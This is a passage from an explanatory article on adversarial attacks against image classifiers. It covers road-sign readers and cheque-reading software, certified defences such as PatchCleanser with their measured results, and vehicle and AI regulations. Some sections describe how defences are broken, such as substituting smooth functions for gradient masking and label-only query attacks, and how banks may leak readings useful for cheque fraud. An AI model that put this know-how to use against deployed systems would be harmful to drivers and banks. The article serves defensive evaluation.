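Here *σ* is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of the attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 1.16. A sticker five pixels square on a colour image covers 75 numbers, and turning it from black to white makes a change of √75, or about 8.7. The guarantee is far too small for stickers, but it can cover faint changes across a whole picture.

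### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences stopped working once attackers took them into account. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences of various kinds. Later work found that detecting an adversarial example is as hard as classifying it correctly.

Hiding the gradient is often mistaken for real protection. Binarisation, for example, removes most tiny changes to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. An attacker who knows this can run the real binarisation when testing a picture, but substitute a smooth function when calculating how to change it. Vassilev and colleagues report that this technique broke several defences that relied on hiding the gradient. If a defence cleans the picture at random, the attacker can average over many random cleanings,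 just as Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera angles. If a defence adds a detector, the attacker can search for a picture that fools both the detector and the classifier.

A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed against the complete system by someone who knows how the defence works. For road signs, it should also include printed signs at several distances and in different light. Testers must also report how many real signs the defended system still reads, because a filter such as NutNet can weaken an attack while also removing nearly all the real signs.

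### How masks can guarantee a reading

A certified defence comes with a proof that applies to every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. PatchCleanser, a certified defence from 2022, protects against stickers by covering parts of the image.

Suppose an image of a stop sign has three parts, A, B and C, and there is a black mask for each. Before anyone attacks it, a tester confirms that the classifier still answers "stop" with any one or two parts covered. That takes six checks: A, B, C, A+B, A+C and B+C. An attacker then puts a sticker in part B. The software doesn't know where the sticker is, so it tries each mask in turn:

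| Parts covered | Sticker visible? | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Speed limit 80 |
| B | No | Stop |
| C | Yes | Speed limit 80 |
| B and A | No | Stop |
| B and C | No | Stop |

The wrong answer has a majority in the first three rows, so a simple vote would fail. PatchCleanser instead takes each mask that gives a minority answer, adds every other mask to it in turn, and accepts the answer if it never changes. "Stop" passes because mask B hides the sticker and the tester has already checked every picture that results.

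A wrong answer can't pass this test, because it would have to stay the same under every second mask, and one of those is B, which hides the sticker and restores the answer "stop". If no disagreeing answer passes, the software keeps the majority answer, which must then be "stop". The proof holds for any sticker that fits under one mask, whatever its pattern.

Saxena and colleagues used 36 overlapping masks on German traffic signs, so each image needed 666 checks. With ordinary training, hardly any signs passed them all. The error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the image, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks, because they hid the number or symbol. The defence gave no guarantee for any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

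To solve this, the team trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of these masks, with extra training on the central masks. The table shows the results on 2,000 images with PatchCleanser running.

| Classifier | Training | Ordinary signs read correctly | Signs with a guarantee | Attacked signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
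| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The team designed the attacks in the last column without taking PatchCleanser into account. An attacker who did might lower the best result below 85.7%. But no patch of the permitted size could lower it below 60.0% on these images, and this guaranteed minimum is the main advantage of a certified defence.

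The defence makes the classifier less accurate and requires much more computation. An undefended ResNet-50 misread 0.8% of unaltered signs, while the best defended version misread 6.3%, almost eight times as many. The software also has to run the classifier at least 36 times per image, and up to 666 times when different masks give different results. At 30 frames a second, that is between 1,080 and about 20,000 runs a second.

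The guarantee holds for one square patch covering 2.4% of the image's pixels, while the stickers that Zhao and colleagues used covered 20% to 25% of a sign. It also applies only to a classifier that receives a ready-cropped sign, so it can't stop a detector from missing the sign or from reporting one on a billboard. All the patches were digital, and the team leaves physical stickers to future work.

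Training can't fully solve the problem of the hidden number either, because no classifier can reliably tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign if two masks cover everything that distinguishes them. Saxena and colleagues don't report how many speed limit signs had a guarantee after the new training, although misreading these signs would matter most.

Another limitation is that the tester needs a clean picture and its correct label, while a car may only ever see the sign with the sticker on it. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this and is, by its own account, the first mask-based defence that can certify the recovered label of an already patched image after deployment.

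### Checking against other evidence

A car can check the camera's reading of a sign against a stored map, which a sticker can't change. In an invented example, an altered sign fools the camera on 80% of approaches and the map is wrong at 2% of signs. If the errors are independent, both fail on 1.6% of approaches. A mediocre second source can therefore help more than a better camera model.

The difficult part is deciding what the car should do when the sources disagree. A car that stops whenever either source reports a stop sign still stops at false signs, and one that stops only when both do ignores road workers' temporary signs. For speed limits, choosing the lower value would have prevented a Tesla from adopting 85 mph in place of 35 mph, but it would not protect a car from a false 5 km/h sign.

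Cars could record the signs they pass, which would provide more recent evidence than a map, and report any sign that has vanished or changed since the day before. But a genuine change by road workers would look the same at first, and an altered sign that stayed up for weeks could enter the shared record as the normal one. Spatial memorisation already does something similar by accident, but only during a single approach to a sign.

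Some cars already combine cameras with maps, but the tests by Wang, Ma and their colleagues did not measure how many altered signs this would catch. Using data from earlier drives to detect altered signs is best treated as a proposal. Chang and colleagues did measure the effect of their check on written signs, but its models all relied on the same picture, so it did not provide independent evidence as a map does.

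### What carries over to cheques

Comparing the amounts in figures and words is already a check of this kind, and it is the one Balkanski and colleagues tested on commercial software. Banks could also hide the software's confidence scores, limit the number of queries and have people review more cheques. The evidence on these measures comes mostly from other systems, so their effect on attacks like SCAR is uncertain.

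SCAR needs the model's confidence scores, but Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that need only the final label. The attacker starts with a picture that the model already misreads and gradually makes it more like the genuine one, undoing any step that restores the right label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, compared with about 10,400 for SCAR on a cheque. The comparison favours the recent methods, because they didn't have to make two readers of black and white images give the same wrong amount. Hiding the scores would make an attack harder, but probably not impossible.

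Banks may also reveal more than they intend to. When Gjomemo's team mistyped an amount, the server prompted them to correct it, so they could tell whether their figure matched the server's own reading.

A limit on queries would be more effective against someone who has only a banking app. At ten attempted deposits a day, 10,400 queries would take almost three years. Neither a limit nor the query filter that Balkanski's team proposed would hinder someone who runs a copy of the software in private.

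Human review works well against a misread cheque because anyone can see the true amount. But a rule that sends only doubtful readings to a person could have missed the false 701 dollars, because both readers gave it a confidence of at least 80%. A rule that sends every cheque above a set amount to a person would catch all misread cheques over that limit and restrict a thief to smaller gains. Either rule takes staff time. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied passes uncertain cases to analysts, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases.

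### What the rules demand

Carmakers' legal duties come mainly from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a vehicle security regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU's AI Act and the NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues mention adversarial examples, but neither directly requires carmakers to defend against them.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | Test with altered signs |
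|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding for vehicle approval | Risk assessment, protection, testing and yearly reports | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028, but on cars only indirectly | Measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | Not specified |
| NIST guide | Voluntary | Evaluation of defences against strong adaptive attacks | Not specified |

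### UN Regulation No. 155

Under this regulation, an authority may approve a type of vehicle only if the manufacturer has assessed its security risks, protected it against them and tested the protection. The authority, alone or with the manufacturer, must then test a sample of the measures on a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protection still works. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security company VicOne, the rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

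The regulation doesn't mention altered road signs. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held to a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help against an attacker who never touches the car. A separate entry suggests comparing data from different sources, which is similar to checking a sign against a map.

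However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and use a different remedy where the listed one doesn't fit. A manufacturer that rated altered signs as a high risk would therefore have to protect its cars and test that protection, and the authority might also test it. If the manufacturer rated the risk as low, it could probably get approval without testing its cars on altered signs.

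The regulation also requires cars to support the forensic analysis of attacks. UNECE doesn't require the data for this analysis to include camera images, which could show investigators the sticker even after someone had peeled it off.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no minimum success rate and no particular test, though the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Another paragraph of the article covers ordinary faults and errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness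 from natural robustness, which concerns unintentional changes, such as a shift in the kind of data a model receives.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

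Neither date is a deadline for cars, because the EU's vehicle approval laws are in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to that section. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, links the August 2028 date to Section A. Under the European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed vehicle rules about AI used as a safety component. Whether carmakers will have to defend against adversarial signs therefore depends on how the Commission writes those rules.

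Some sign readers may not count as safety components. The 2026 changes exclude AI used only for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger people. A system that sets a car's speed seems much more likely to count as a safety component than one that only shows a symbol on the dashboard. Cheque reading doesn't appear to be among the uses in Annex III, so Article 15 probably doesn't cover it.

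### The NIST guide

NIST's 2025 guide provides a common vocabulary and assesses which defences have remained effective. The three most promising, according to the guide, are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's output but is still too slow for many large models. A carmaker or bank could use the guide to design a demanding test, but it has no legal force and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.
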